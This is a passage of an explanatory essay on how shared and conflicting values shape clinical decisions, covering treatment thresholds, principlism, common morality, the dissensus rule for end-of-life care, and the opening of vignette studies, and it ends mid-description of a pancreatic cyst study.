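# Shared values and disagreement in clinical medicine, and what they mean for AI decision support

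## Facts, values and thresholds in a clinical decision

A clinical decision is a choice about one patient's care, such as whether to test, treat, operate, wait or stop. It depends partly on facts (how likely the disease is, how often the drug works) and partly on values, meaning what a person or organization counts as good or bad in an outcome or action, and how much weight they give it. Doctors and philosophers disagree about how far the people around a patient share the same values, and about whether medicine needs them to. This disagreement also matters for software, because any program that recommends a treatment relies on somebody's judgment about how to weigh benefit against harm.

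*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a 14-year-old boy whose height has stayed at the tenth percentile, meaning that about nine in ten boys his age are taller. In a stimulation test, which prompts the body to release growth hormone and measures the peak level, his peak was 8. A normal peak is above 10 in the United States but above 7 in many other countries. He has no known mutation that affects height, and nobody has found another cause. His bones look like those of a 15-year-old, so his growth is not running late. Treatment would mean daily injections for two years, with rare side effects, and might add 2 cm to his adult height or nothing.

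The boy might think even the chance of 2 cm worth the effort. His doctor might look at the same odds and see two years of injections for little or no gain. His parents, the insurer and the drug maker have their own stakes in the decision, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, will argue for whichever side a user assigns it. Some of the controversy is about diagnosis, because the boy's peak of 8 is below normal in the United States but normal elsewhere. But Yu and colleagues attribute at least as much of it to the trade-off between risk and benefit, which each party weighs differently. They contrast him with an 8-year-old whose treatment is uncontroversial, a child below the third percentile with a peak under 2 and a mutation that disables the hormone's gene.

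Regulators have faced a case similar to the boy's. Children are diagnosed with idiopathic short stature when they are much shorter than average and no medical cause can be found. (The boy is too tall for this diagnosis, since the usual cut-off is two standard deviations below the mean, near the second percentile.) Murano (2020), in *A Disability Bioethics Reading of the FDA and EMA Evaluations*, compared how two agencies handled drug makers' applications to sell growth hormone for this condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2003 and called a gain of 7 cm "clinically meaningful". The European Medicines Agency (EMA) refused in 2007 and called 6–7 cm "only a modest benefit". Neither agency had evidence that the drug improved children's psychological well-being. The FDA reasoned that being very short is a disadvantage whatever the cause, and that children with other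 conditions were already getting the drug for their height. The EMA regarded the treatment as long-term and cosmetic, given to healthy children.

Values were only part of this disagreement. The European agency was also concerned about long-term risks of tumours and diabetes, and some of its experts doubted the height figure, which came from a study without a control group. Still, the two agencies valued nearly the same number of centimetres very differently. Payers may also decide differently from regulators. South Korea approved the treatment in 2009, but its public insurance does not cover it, according to *Height outcomes in Korean children with idiopathic short stature*.

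There are two competing explanations of how medicine copes with cases like these. One is that clinical decisions are based on values that doctors, patients, hospitals and societies share. The other is that people with different values interact under rules that let them act without agreeing.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) relies on a version of the shared-values claim when it contrasts AI development with medicine, which it describes as having common aims, long-standing professional norms and fiduciary duties to put the client's interests first. Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu (2015), in *In Favour of Medical Dissensus*, defend the rival view for decisions at the end of life. They argue that professionals who agree on the facts may well apply different values, and that a family should be able to choose to limit treatment without the team first reaching consensus. Fulford,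 in *Neuroscience and Values*, relies on "good process" where values conflict and leaves the search for right outcomes to ethics.

The two claims may be closer than they sound. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* accepts that longer life and better quality of life are widely agreed goals, but notes that they can conflict and that people dispute what a good life is. People can agree on which goods matter and still disagree about how much weight to give each one, and fairly simple mathematics shows how much a decision can depend on those weights.

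### The treatment threshold

Evidence comes in degrees, while a prescription is a matter of yes or no. Something has to connect the two, and in the 1970s the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a threshold: the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. It starts from four possible outcomes, each with a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is for someone. (Researchers can obtain such numbers by asking people what risks they would run to escape a condition, among other ways.)

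| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U₁ | U₂ |
| Do not treat | U₃ | U₄ |

If p is the probability of disease, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

Treat: p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂

Do not treat: p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄

Now let B be the net benefit of treating a sick patient, U₁ − U₃, and H the net harm of treating a healthy one, U₄ − U₂. Treating comes out ahead when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Rearranged, the rule is to treat when

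p > H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. Malaria can kill quickly, so the ratio is high and a doctor may treat on a fairly slight suspicion. A doctor who sees a suspicious spot on a lung will want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. The formula can also be used to infer the values behind a threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* shows that someone who treats at a 5% risk and no lower is in effect judging an untreated case to be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

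Suppose two doctors, Ames and Cole, see the same patient and agree that the probability of disease is 15%. Ames judges the benefit of treating a sick patient to be 9 times the harm of treating a healthy one, which gives a treatment threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so Ames treats. Cole judges it to be 4 times the harm, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so Cole does not. If 100 such patients were treated, 15 of them sick and 85 healthy, both doctors would count 85 units of harm, but Ames would count 15 × 9 = 135 units of benefit and Cole only 15 × 4 = 60. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake or missed a fact about the patient.

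In the next case, both doctors use the 9 to 1 weighting but estimate different probabilities. Ames still says 15%, while Cole, who has asked one more question about the patient's history, says 5%. Ames again treats and Cole does not, and the medical record looks the same as before, but this time a short conversation might resolve the disagreement.

Agreement can mislead in the same way. A doctor who puts the probability at 15% with a threshold of 10% and a colleague who puts it at 25% with a threshold of 20% will both treat, even though they differ on the facts and on the values. An observer can learn from a single decision only whether the doctor's probability was above or below their threshold.

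### What goes into the weights

It is tempting to read p as the factual part of the formula and the ratio of B to H as the part about values. That is too neat, because B and H depend on what the treatment does as well as on how much anyone cares. Djulbegovic and colleagues separate the two by rewriting the threshold as

(V × h) / (R × M)

where M is the risk of a bad outcome in a sick patient without treatment, R the share of that risk which treatment removes, h the risk of harm from the treatment itself, and V the decision-maker's weight on that harm relative to the bad outcome.

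An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose the untreated disease causes serious damage in 40% of cases, treatment halves that risk, and treatment itself causes serious damage in 2% of cases. With V at 1, the threshold is 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 10%, the same as Ames's. A doctor who considers treatment harm twice as bad as the disease's damage sets V at 2 and gets Cole's threshold of 20%. But a doctor with V at 1 who believes the drug removes only a quarter of the risk also gets 20%. So even if a researcher could observe Cole's threshold directly, the researcher couldn't tell from it whether Cole cares more about side effects or has less faith in the drug.

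The model has known weaknesses as a description of how doctors decide. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians seldom use it, partly because its thresholds have looked implausibly far from those seen in practice, and that people often violate expected utility theory, on which it rests. The model also needs care when the outcome defines the disease. For a patient who has already had one blood clot and may have another, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a separate threshold for how high the risk of recurrence must be to justify more treatment. The version above also assumes that no further test is available. When there is one, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two thresholds, and the doctor withholds treatment below the lower, tests between them, and treats above the upper.

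None of this determines whose utilities belong in the formula. Yu and colleagues say one of the basic lessons of decision analysis is that competing parties' utilities are incompatible, and the growth hormone case involves five parties.

### Why doctors disagree

Two clinicians may treat similar patients differently because their values differ, but there are other possible explanations. Evidence that they disagree supports either claim about values only to the extent that it rules out those other explanations.

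| Source of disagreement | What happens | Where it enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| Different information | One doctor has a test result or a piece of history that the other lacks | p |
| Different beliefs about what works | The doctors read the evidence on a treatment differently | B and H, through the expected effects |
| Different skill | One doctor diagnoses more accurately, or operates with fewer complications | The accuracy of p; the real size of B and H |
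| Different values | The doctors expect the same outcomes and weigh them differently | B and H, through the utilities |
| Different incentives | The doctor, hospital or payer gains or loses by the choice | An extra term that is no part of the patient's benefit or harm |
| Random inconsistency | The same doctor would decide the same case otherwise on another day | An unstable p or an unstable threshold |

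The threshold also depends on the surgeon's skill, which is easy to overlook. A surgeon with few complications has a larger B and a smaller H than a less skilled colleague, and is therefore right to operate at a lower probability of disease, even if the two share the same values and the same beliefs about the published evidence.

In practice, these sources of disagreement are hard to separate. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* describes how rates of surgery for enlarged prostates varied widely between regions of the United States in the early 1980s. The variation was driven by what local urologists believed about benefit and harm, and patients mostly followed their urologist's advice. Later in the decade, studies showed that the operation made urination easier, but with much more incontinence and sexual dysfunction than the profession had appreciated. Better evidence could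 correct urologists' beliefs about these outcomes, but could not establish how much a given man would mind each one. Men differed in this, yet most decisions had rested on the urologist's own weighting.

*Variability of the impact of adverse events on physicians’ decision making* found that physicians also differ substantially in how much importance they attach to the same adverse events. This is fairly direct evidence that their weights differ, but the survey did not measure actual treatment decisions, so any effect on practice is an inference.

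Older lists divide the causes differently. *Inter-doctor variations in the assessment of functional incapacities by insurance physicians* summarises one by Eisenberg, which includes practice style, personal characteristics, the influence of colleagues, and uncertainty and how doctors handle it. Clinicians favour similar terms. On a scale from 1 to 4, respondents to the survey in *Practice variation and practice guidelines* rated the influence of clinician style (3.3) and experience (3.2) on variation slightly above that of differences between patients (3.0) and patients' preferences (2.9). But "style" could mean almost anything in the table above. A doctor who operates early may be optimistic about surgery, good at it, well paid for it, or unusually averse to leaving a disease untreated.

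### Principles, preferences and shared decisions

The American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles of medical ethics, and the framework built on them is called principlism. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* describes respect for autonomy as leaving people free of controlling constraints, informing them properly and helping them decide for themselves. It describes beneficence as preventing harm, doing good, and balancing an action's likely goods against its likely harms, and nonmaleficence as not inflicting harm. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, describe the fourth principle, justice, as a fair balance between individual and public goods. Each principle is binding unless a more important one overrides it. The principles routinely conflict,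 and the framework deliberately does not rank them, so reasonable physicians may resolve the same conflict differently.

All four principles bear on the short boy's case: his own wish for treatment (autonomy), the 2 cm (beneficence), the injections and their risks (nonmaleficence), and whatever else the insurer could do with the money (justice). Everyone involved could endorse every principle and still disagree about whether to treat him. The principles fit the threshold formula only in part. Beneficence and nonmaleficence translate readily into B and H, but autonomy is largely about who sets the numbers, and justice involves people other than the patient.

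Often every plausible weighting of the outcomes favours the same choice. A broken hip is painful and easy to diagnose, and both surgeons and patients want it repaired. *Preference-sensitive care*, a briefing from the Dartmouth Atlas Project, a research group that maps American medical practice, distinguishes such cases from treatments that involve significant trade-offs in the length or quality of life. A decision is preference-sensitive when the options are all medically reasonable and their ranking depends on what the patient values. The standard example is early breast cancer. Trials have shown that survival is about the same whether a surgeon removes the whole breast or only the tumour. A woman who loses the breast may wear a prosthesis or have it reconstructed. Keeping it can mean radiation or chemotherapy and living with the risk that the cancer comes back locally. More research on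 survival would not settle which she would prefer, and the Dartmouth Atlas Project holds that her opinion of the outcomes, not her doctor's, should decide the treatment.

Shared decision-making is the usual proposal for including the patient's weights in the choice. The clinician and patient decide on care together, using the best available evidence and what matters to the patient. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) divides the process into three steps. In "choice talk", the clinician makes sure the patient knows there is more than one reasonable option. In "option talk", the clinician describes the options in detail, often with a decision aid, a tool such as a leaflet or website that explains benefits and harms. In "decision talk", the clinician helps the patient work out what matters most and choose. The steps need not run in strict order, and patients may want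 time away from the clinic to think or talk to other people.

Elwyn and colleagues say openly that the method rests on the value judgement that individual self-determination is a desirable goal, and that clinicians who do not accept this are unlikely to practise it. They also acknowledge that some patients come from cultures with no tradition of individuals deciding alone, and that others would prefer not to have the choice when a doctor first offers it.

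## The philosophical dispute: does medicine have one morality?

Shared decision-making rests on self-determination, a value that some clinicians and patients do not put first. Several writers have argued that there are other values everyone in medicine does hold, but they disagree about whether these come from a morality common to all decent people, the nature of healing, or the aims and institutions of the profession.

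### The case for shared values

Common morality, as Beauchamp and Childress use the term, is the set of norms that all morally committed people accept, whatever their culture. *A Defense of Universal Principles and Common Morality in Biomedical Ethics* (Beauchamp, 2016) gives as examples the rules against killing and causing pain, and the duties to tell the truth, rescue people in danger and look after the young. On this account, the four principles of medical ethics are selected from this larger set of norms. Some European critics have read the framework as American individualism, so Beauchamp is especially firm that autonomy does not outrank the other three principles.

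Hospitals and countries follow different rules. Beauchamp explains this by saying that people everywhere start from the same general principles and then "specify" them, turning them into detailed rules for their own setting. Two hospitals can therefore handle informed consent differently while both respecting autonomy. The Danish bioethicist Søren Holm had suggested that the principles might point to important parts of morality in every culture, while their content and strength varied between cultures. Beauchamp answers that he and Childress have held this view all along. This is a significant concession, because the relative strength of two principles settles a conflict between them.

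Beauchamp also makes a factual claim. He knows of no study that has found a culture rejecting the basic norms rather than interpreting them differently, but he admits that nobody has yet done the research that would help confirm the norms are universal. It is hard to see how anyone could do it if accepting the norms is part of what makes a person morally committed. People who reject the norms would not count as morally committed, so no survey could find a counterexample. Beauchamp mentions that critics worry about circularity and calls the problem tedious and complicated, but does not pursue it further.

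Beauchamp and Childress did not add the theory of common morality to their textbook until the fourth edition, in 1994. *Principles and Duties* (Baker, 2022) describes it as a replacement for their earlier attempt to justify the principles by ethical theory. *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (Childress and Beauchamp, 2021) still defends it against new objections. So the principles are older than the theory now used to justify them, and a clinician can use them without accepting that theory.

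In *The Moral Foundations of the Patient–Physician Relationship*, the American physician Edmund Pellegrino derives doctors' duties from three features of any clinical encounter. A sick person is anxious, dependent and easy to exploit. A doctor who asks "How can I help?" is making a promise (the word "profession" comes from the Latin for an open declaration). And healing aims at the good of the particular patient, without which it would not be healing. The resulting duties include competence, fidelity to trust and respect for the patient's choices, and Pellegrino believes they hold in any culture or century. Philosophers call such a view an internal morality of medicine because it comes from the practice of medicine rather than from a general ethical theory.

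"The good of the patient" can mean many things, so Pellegrino (2005), in *The “Telos” of Medicine and the Good of the Patient*, divides it into four ranked levels. The lowest is the medical good, such as a working kidney or relief from pain. The second is the good as the patient sees it, including the risks and burdens he will accept. The third is his good as a human being with dignity and reason, and the highest is his spiritual good. A blood transfusion may be medically right for a Jehovah's Witness, but on this ranking it cannot heal her, because it violates her highest good.

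Pellegrino therefore gives an order of priority, which Beauchamp and Childress decline to do. But much of the content of his levels comes from the patient. Only the patient can define the second level, and the fourth depends on what the patient believes. Two doctors who fully share Pellegrino's view of medicine could still conclude that two patients with the same disease should receive opposite treatments. Doctors who share a morality might also have very little of it in common with their patients. Pellegrino thinks the doctor's own beliefs and integrity deserve respect too, so the patient's values do not automatically prevail, and he describes conflicts between doctors' and patients' values as a growing problem in clinical ethics.

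Pellegrino also reports that the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, brought together an international group to settle what medicine is for, and the group could not agree. He blames the participants for defining medicine so broadly that it included almost everything. He may be right, but if the aim of medicine were plain from its practice, we might expect people who had studied that practice to agree on it.

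*A Method in Search of a Purpose* (Arras, 2001) raises harder problems for an internal morality. The norms internal to medicine conflict, and nothing inside medicine ranks them. A doctor who says "we heal, we don't kill" will refuse to help a dying patient end her life, while a colleague who takes the relief of suffering just as seriously may feel bound to help. Both can appeal to the purpose of medicine. Some norms that now seem essential to medicine also came from outside it. Informed consent reached American medicine from law and liberal political philosophy, over the protests of many physicians in the early 1970s. Doctors have not always accepted even the duty to treat contagious patients. When plague came, they traditionally left for the countryside with their rich patrons.

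In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt compares medicine with AI development without relying on a theory of medicine's essence. By 2019, companies and governments had drawn up at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, many of them close to medicine's four. Mittelstadt doubts that such principles will do for AI what they have done for medicine. Doctors aim at the patient's health and well-being, and though they argue about what health is, their interests and their patients' align at some basic level, whereas companies that develop AI owe their first duty to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms, bodies such as ethics committees and licensing boards that turn principles into working rules, and courts and regulators that can punish doctors who break them.

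Of these four advantages, only the common aim (with the duties that protect it) is clearly a matter of shared values. Professional norms partly reflect shared values, but they change over time. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, stressed the doctor's paternal duty to do good, and later versions gave increasing weight to the patient's autonomy. The other two advantages are institutions, so someone who thinks medicine works through rules and procedures, whatever its members believe, could accept at least half of Mittelstadt's contrast.

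### Moral strangers, good process and moral craft

The American philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr. made the most radical case against a shared morality. He called people "moral strangers" when they lack the common premises to settle a dispute by argument, or a common moral authority to settle it for them. Two Orthodox Jews who disagree about switching off a ventilator might both accept a rabbi's ruling, but an Orthodox Jew and an atheist have no such authority in common. Engelhardt held that reason alone cannot supply the missing premises, so the only authority left in a society of moral strangers is the permission of the people involved. Under his principle of permission, a doctor may not treat a competent patient without agreement, but the principle gives no guidance on what is worth agreeing to.

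The principle works best for a competent adult deciding about her own body. A newborn cannot give permission. Someone has to judge whether a confused patient can, and different tests of capacity build in different values. Before any patient can agree to a treatment, a doctor has already ruled out others because their harms outweigh their benefits. Engelhardt's starting point can also be challenged. If moral strangers are by definition people with no shared premises, it follows trivially that they can't reason their way to agreement, but that doesn't show that doctors and patients are such strangers. In 1970 a doctor named Robert Browne told a 16-year-old patient's father that she was on birth control, because he believed this was in her interest. Bioethicists with very different philosophies now agree that he should not have. They still argue about other limits to confidentiality, but their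 agreement on this case shows that they share some moral premises.

Fulford, a British psychiatrist and philosopher, is less pessimistic. His "values-based practice" is a set of skills and procedures designed as a partner to evidence-based medicine. It starts from mutual respect for differences in values. Clinicians learn to notice and discuss the values involved, including their own, and may balance them differently for different patients. But even a good process can end without agreement when someone has to act that night.

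Parker (2025), in *Moral craft*, deals with stalemate directly. He is a value pluralist who thinks there are several basic values that conflict, with no master value to rank them. In his view, clinicians handle these conflicts through "moral craftsmanship", a practical skill that experienced staff use daily, often without regarding it as ethics. His main example is an invented patient, Rachel, who is in her early twenties. Her mother died young of breast cancer, and Rachel wants a genetic test to learn whether she has inherited the risk. Her identical twin, Michelle, is adamant that she does not want to know. Because the sisters have the same genes, Rachel's result would also reveal whether Michelle has inherited the risk.

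A good genetic counsellor would talk to each sister separately, find out what each one fears, help them talk to each other and give them time. This often works. Rachel might promise to keep her result to herself, for instance, although a preventive operation would reveal it. When it doesn't work, the health systems Parker knows would give Rachel her test. He points out that this rule settles what the counsellor should do but doesn't resolve the problem, because Michelle still has a complaint.

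Parker argues that people can reason about a choice between values that have no common scale, rather than merely "plumping" for one side. He gives a case based on his work with genetics professionals. A religious woman who believes abortion is wrong is already caring for a severely disabled child when she learns that the fetus in her second pregnancy has the same disorder. After long and painful reflection, she ends the pregnancy because she does not think she could look after two such children well. She has regrets but thinks she chose rightly. Parker is persuasive that she reached her decision by reasoning, but another woman with the same beliefs could reason just as carefully and continue the pregnancy. The example therefore shows that people can decide well without a ranking of values, but it gives no reason to expect them to decide alike.

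### Do shared principles decide hard cases?

A defender of common morality could accept all of this and reply that everyone in Parker's examples holds the same principles and disagrees only about how much weight to give each one. The reply is partly right, because nobody in the genetics clinic denies that Michelle's wishes and Rachel's cancer risk both matter.

It does not settle decisions, though, just as the four principles did not settle whether to give the short boy growth hormone. Clinicians can use unranked principles to choose an option only if it does at least as well as its rivals on every principle, or if it is so far ahead that any sensible weighting would favor it, as with a broken hip. Such cases make up most of a working day in medicine, but they are not the ones considered hard.

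The twins' case is even more awkward because both sisters can appeal to the same principle. Each wants to make a decision about her own body and future. Ranking autonomy above everything else would not help a hospital choose between Rachel's autonomy and Michelle's.

Shared principles do rule out some actions. The counsellor may not test Rachel and tell Michelle that no test took place, and may not bully either sister into giving way. The principles also determine which choices need a justification, so a counsellor who tests Rachel owes Michelle a reason. But agreement on the principles is not enough to justify whatever rule the clinic finally adopts. Mittelstadt argues that wide agreement on a principle does not carry over to the specific norms people derive from it, and that each step from principle to rule needs its own justification. If a value includes the weight someone gives it, people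 who agree on the four principles but weigh them differently share only part of their values, and in a hard case the decision depends on the weights they disagree about.

### Consensus and dissensus at the end of life

Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu's case for accepting disagreement begins with Sean and Susan Cooper, a couple in the last months of pregnancy whose baby had an abnormal airway and several other serious problems. He would probably need surgery right after birth to open a breathing hole in his neck, and more operations later. With surgery he would most likely survive, perhaps with normal intelligence. The neonatologist who counselled the parents believed that surgery was in the baby's interests, and most of his colleagues agreed. But one colleague whose judgement he respected would have supported comfort care alone if the parents wanted it, and the obstetric team also thought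 that reasonable. The question is whether anyone should have offered the Coopers the option of letting their son die.

Under what Wilkinson and colleagues call the professional consensus requirement, doctors may discuss limiting treatment with a family, and go ahead with it, only if the treating team agrees. A 2003 Australasian intensive care statement imposed a rule of this kind. British guidance from the same year was softer, calling unanimity desirable but perhaps unobtainable. "Consensus" in such documents can mean everyone, nearly everyone (over 90%, say) or a bare majority, and Wilkinson and colleagues reject the requirement in all three senses. Their argument concerns patients who cannot decide for themselves and have left no instructions, since a competent patient may refuse treatment whatever the team thinks.

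They first acknowledge the reasons for requiring the team to agree. A united team spares the family some of the burden and guilt of deciding, and doctors feel more confident and less exposed to prosecution when their colleagues agree with them. A group may also be better than one person at finding the right answer. Finally, death is irreversible, so one neonatal unit kept treating a baby whenever even one member of staff wanted to, reasoning that it could always reassess the baby later.

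Their main objection is that the requirement imposes doctors' values on the family, who will hear only about options that fit the team's shared values. Doctors are a poor stand-in for patients here. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a simulated intensive-care case in which the patient and his wife stated his wishes clearly and fewer than half of the doctors followed them. If the team must agree unanimously or nearly so, its most conservative member also holds a veto, whatever the family and everyone else believe. Some patients will then spend longer on treatment that does them no good. The legal worry is weaker than it looks, because the test in English negligence law is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision, and that body need not be a majority.

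Wilkinson and colleagues propose replacing consensus with a rule of professional dissensus. Doctors may discuss limiting treatment, and may limit it if the family wishes, when at least one member of the team would endorse doing so. That person must have reflected on the case and discussed it, and must be willing to take over the patient's care. The decision must be lawful, and the doctor must document the reasons. A hospital could also insist on an ethics consultation to check that the plan is reasonable, but the consultation wouldn't aim to get everyone to agree. For the Coopers, one neonatologist's considered support would be enough to make comfort care an option. Wilkinson and colleagues would ideally have doctors from both sides meet the parents together and explain why they disagree.

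### Are several doctors more likely to be right?

The claim that several heads are better than one has a mathematical form, which goes back to the 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that five judges vote on it independently, and that each has a 60% chance of being right. A majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 ≈ 0.68

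If five judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 68% of the time. With 25 judges, the figure rises to about 85%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time with five judges and 15% with 25. Adding judges makes a group more accurate only when its members are right more than half the time.

Wilkinson and colleagues use the second half of the theorem against the consensus requirement. They argue that doctors may do worse than chance on some moral questions, for instance if their training pushes them all in the same direction. This is possible, but they give no evidence of how often it happens. A more common problem is that doctors' judgments aren't independent. If five consultants trained together and have just discussed the case, their agreement may be little better evidence than one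 consultant's opinion.

The theorem also concerns majority votes, and neither of the two disputed rules is a majority rule. The same arithmetic applies to all three rules, again assuming five independent doctors who are each right 60% of the time about whether to stop treatment.

| Stopping is allowed if | Chance it is allowed when stopping is right | Chance it is allowed when stopping is wrong |
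|---|---|---|
| All five doctors endorse it | 8% | 1% |
| At least three endorse it | 68% | 32% |
| At least one endorses it | 99% | 92% |

A strict consensus rule almost never lets a team stop treatment, whether stopping would be right or wrong. With judges this unreliable, the dissensus rule rules out almost no decisions to stop, so the choice passes to the family, who can still say no. Wilkinson and colleagues would probably not mind, since giving families the choice is the point of their proposal. But the rule's safety then depends heavily on the family's judgement and on the requirement, which the calculation leaves out, that the endorsing doctor be ready to take over the care.

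Like a treatment threshold, the choice between these voting rules depends on how bad it is to end a life that should have continued, compared with prolonging one that should have been allowed to end. People who disagree about that will also disagree about the voting rule, so a team cannot avoid its differences over values by agreeing to vote.

### Does disagreement mean there is no right answer?

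Condorcet's theorem assumes that there is a right answer. Persistent disagreement among good doctors does not by itself show that there isn't one. American urologists once held very different beliefs about the benefits and harms of prostate surgery, even though there were facts about those all along. Disagreement shows that there is no right answer only if it would persist even when everyone knew the facts and reasoned well. Bedside arguments among tired people with incomplete information are poor evidence that it would.

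What the disagreement shows depends partly on what makes a moral judgement right. On a subjectivist view, what a person ought to do depends on what that person would want under ideal conditions, such as full information and clear thinking. Wilkinson and colleagues take their version from the philosopher Michael Smith, for whom a person's reasons are the ones that rational people would agree on. These rational people are idealised, so the view does not imply that a real team's consensus is right (and some AI researchers deny that even ideal reasoners would have to converge). A real team knows a great deal about the disease but often little about the patient's life. On the subjectivist view, the right answer can differ from one patient to the next, and a lone doctor who has spent an hour with the family may be closer to it than the rest of the team.

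On an objectivist view, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. If two doctors contradict each other about what is best, at least one is mistaken. The remedy is better reasoning, not counting how many doctors hold each opinion. Wilkinson and colleagues take their account of good reasoning from John Rawls, whose ideal judge knows the facts, keeps an open mind, looks for reasons on both sides and works to overcome prejudice. Objectivism also leaves room for pluralism. If longer life and freedom from suffering are both objectively good but can't be measured on a common scale, two doctors might choose differently without either being wrong.

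Disagreement is therefore compatible with one right answer, several or none. The dissensus rule assumes only that doctors cannot identify the right answer reliably enough to deny a family the choice, not that no right answer exists.

Infants are the hardest test for that claim. The Coopers' son had no wishes or values, so a subjectivist has nothing to idealise. The subjectivist has to use his parents' values instead, and what fits those values might not be good for him. The case for letting families choose is strongest when they can report what the patient would have wanted, which the Coopers could not do.

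### What people who disagree still have to share

The critics of shared morality all rely on values of their own. Engelhardt relies on respect for permission, Fulford on mutual respect, and Wilkinson and colleagues on an honest conversation in which doctors present a family with options that the doctors would not choose themselves. These second-order values govern how people deal with their differences over treatment but leave the choice of treatment open. Medicine therefore seems to need at least some shared values.

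Arras argues that some norms are practical preconditions of medicine. If doctors gossiped, patients would withhold what the doctor needs to know or stay away, so doctors have to keep confidences whatever they think medicine is ultimately for. Arras compares these norms to the eight conditions that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller said a government must meet to make law at all, such as publishing its rules and not demanding the impossible. Marxist and Christian Democratic governments both need to meet them. The argument extends to honesty and consent, because patients who expect to be lied to or operated on against their will have good reason to stay away.

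Meeting preconditions of this sort does not rule out injustice. Arras observes that apartheid South Africa could satisfy Fuller's list and still have wicked laws. Similarly, a hospital could keep every patient's information confidential, tell every patient the truth and follow all its procedures, yet still turn away anyone who was poor.

Doctors can also follow a rule without believing in it. One surgeon asks for consent because she values her patients' self-determination, another because he fears the medical board, but both obtain it. In his later work Engelhardt described his scheme as at best a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement people are willing to live with for the time being. That may be enough for consent, since a missing signature is easy to notice. Honesty is harder to police, because the doctor knows things the patient cannot check. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which having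 a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation both enforced the code and built it into its culture. Enforcement and belief therefore seem to depend on each other, and the procedural view cannot do entirely without shared values.

Second-order values cause disputes as well. In a family where individuals do not decide alone, relatives may disagree about whose consent counts. Even people who agree on that can fail to reach a decision. Parker imagines a couple, Stefan and Marina, whose very premature baby, Layla, has had a brain haemorrhage and depends on a ventilator. Stefan believes all life is sacred and wants to continue treatment. Marina thinks it kinder to let Layla die. Both could agree that the decision belongs to the parents and still disagree about what to do.

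### Objections to dissensus

Under the dissensus rule, a family's options depend on which doctors happen to be on the team. If one doctor in ten would endorse stopping treatment in a given case, a team of five has a 41% chance of including such a doctor and a team of 20 has an 88% chance, so the same family might be offered the choice in a large hospital and not in a small one. A consensus rule also makes the options depend on the team. If one doctor in ten would always refuse, 41% of five-person teams would include a doctor who could block the choice. Records of practice show that care does vary with the doctor, and neither rule prevents this. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that their dissensus rule fails where very few doctors are involved, or where nobody on the team shares the family's outlook. For those cases they turn to guidelines, which would set out the whole range of acceptable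 options and so make them depend less on which doctors are on duty.

Another worry is that some views are unreasonable. A consensus rule gives power to the most conservative doctor, and a dissensus rule might give it to the most permissive, or to one who has misread the scan. To prevent this, Wilkinson and colleagues require that the family want the decision and that the doctor know the facts, defend the decision and take personal charge of the patient. They admit that a team that used to argue about whether comfort care was best for the Coopers' baby might now argue about whether it was a reasonable option. They count this as progress, and it probably is, since people can often accept as reasonable a choice they would not make. But the doctors would still need to agree on where the reasonable range ends.

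Limited resources set part of that boundary. A family's values cannot settle how much of a public health system's budget should go on one patient, and intensive care with almost no chance of success takes beds and staff from other people. The problem grows when the rule covers giving treatment as well as stopping it. Parker reports that Wilkinson and Savulescu extended the rule in this way in a 2019 book inspired by the case of Charlie Gard, a British infant whose parents and hospital went to court over an experimental treatment.

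Some disputed boundaries don't involve money. In *What is Clinical Medicine?* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Nir Ben-Moshe considers a patient who asks a surgeon to amputate a healthy leg because it has always felt alien to her. The dissensus rule does not cover her, since she is neither dying nor unable to decide, but its logic seems to support her request if she can find one thoughtful surgeon who is willing. Many doctors would object that this is not what surgery is for, which appeals to something like Pellegrino's internal morality. Ben-Moshe thinks that professionals and patients construct medicine's norms together, guided by the broad aim of benefiting people who need medical care. The surgeon and his critics could both accept that aim but would still disagree about whether removing the leg benefits her.

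## Experiments that give many clinicians the same case

Clinicians' decisions are usually hard to compare in everyday practice, because one doctor's patients may be older, sicker or keener on surgery than another's. Researchers therefore give many clinicians the same written patient case, called a vignette, and ask each one what they would do. Since the patient is the same, any difference in the answers comes from the clinicians.

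Giving doctors the same vignette removes only one of the usual sources of disagreement, which is having different information about the patient. If they still disagree, someone who thinks doctors share the same values can argue that they disagree about facts rather than values.

### Agreement beyond chance

In *Impact of Next-Generation Sequencing on Surgical Decision-Making in Branch-Duct IPMN*, Remy, Albouys and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in France and Belgium to choose between surgery and surveillance for four invented patients with a kind of pancreatic cyst that can turn into cancer. Pancreatic cancer is highly lethal, but about 9% of patients die within 90 days of an operation on the head of the pancreas, and 5% after one on the tail. Each invented patient had two to four "worrisome features", such as a large cyst or new diabetes, which make surgery reasonable but not obligatory.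 Two easy cases served as a screen, which 130 gastroenterologists and surgeons passed.

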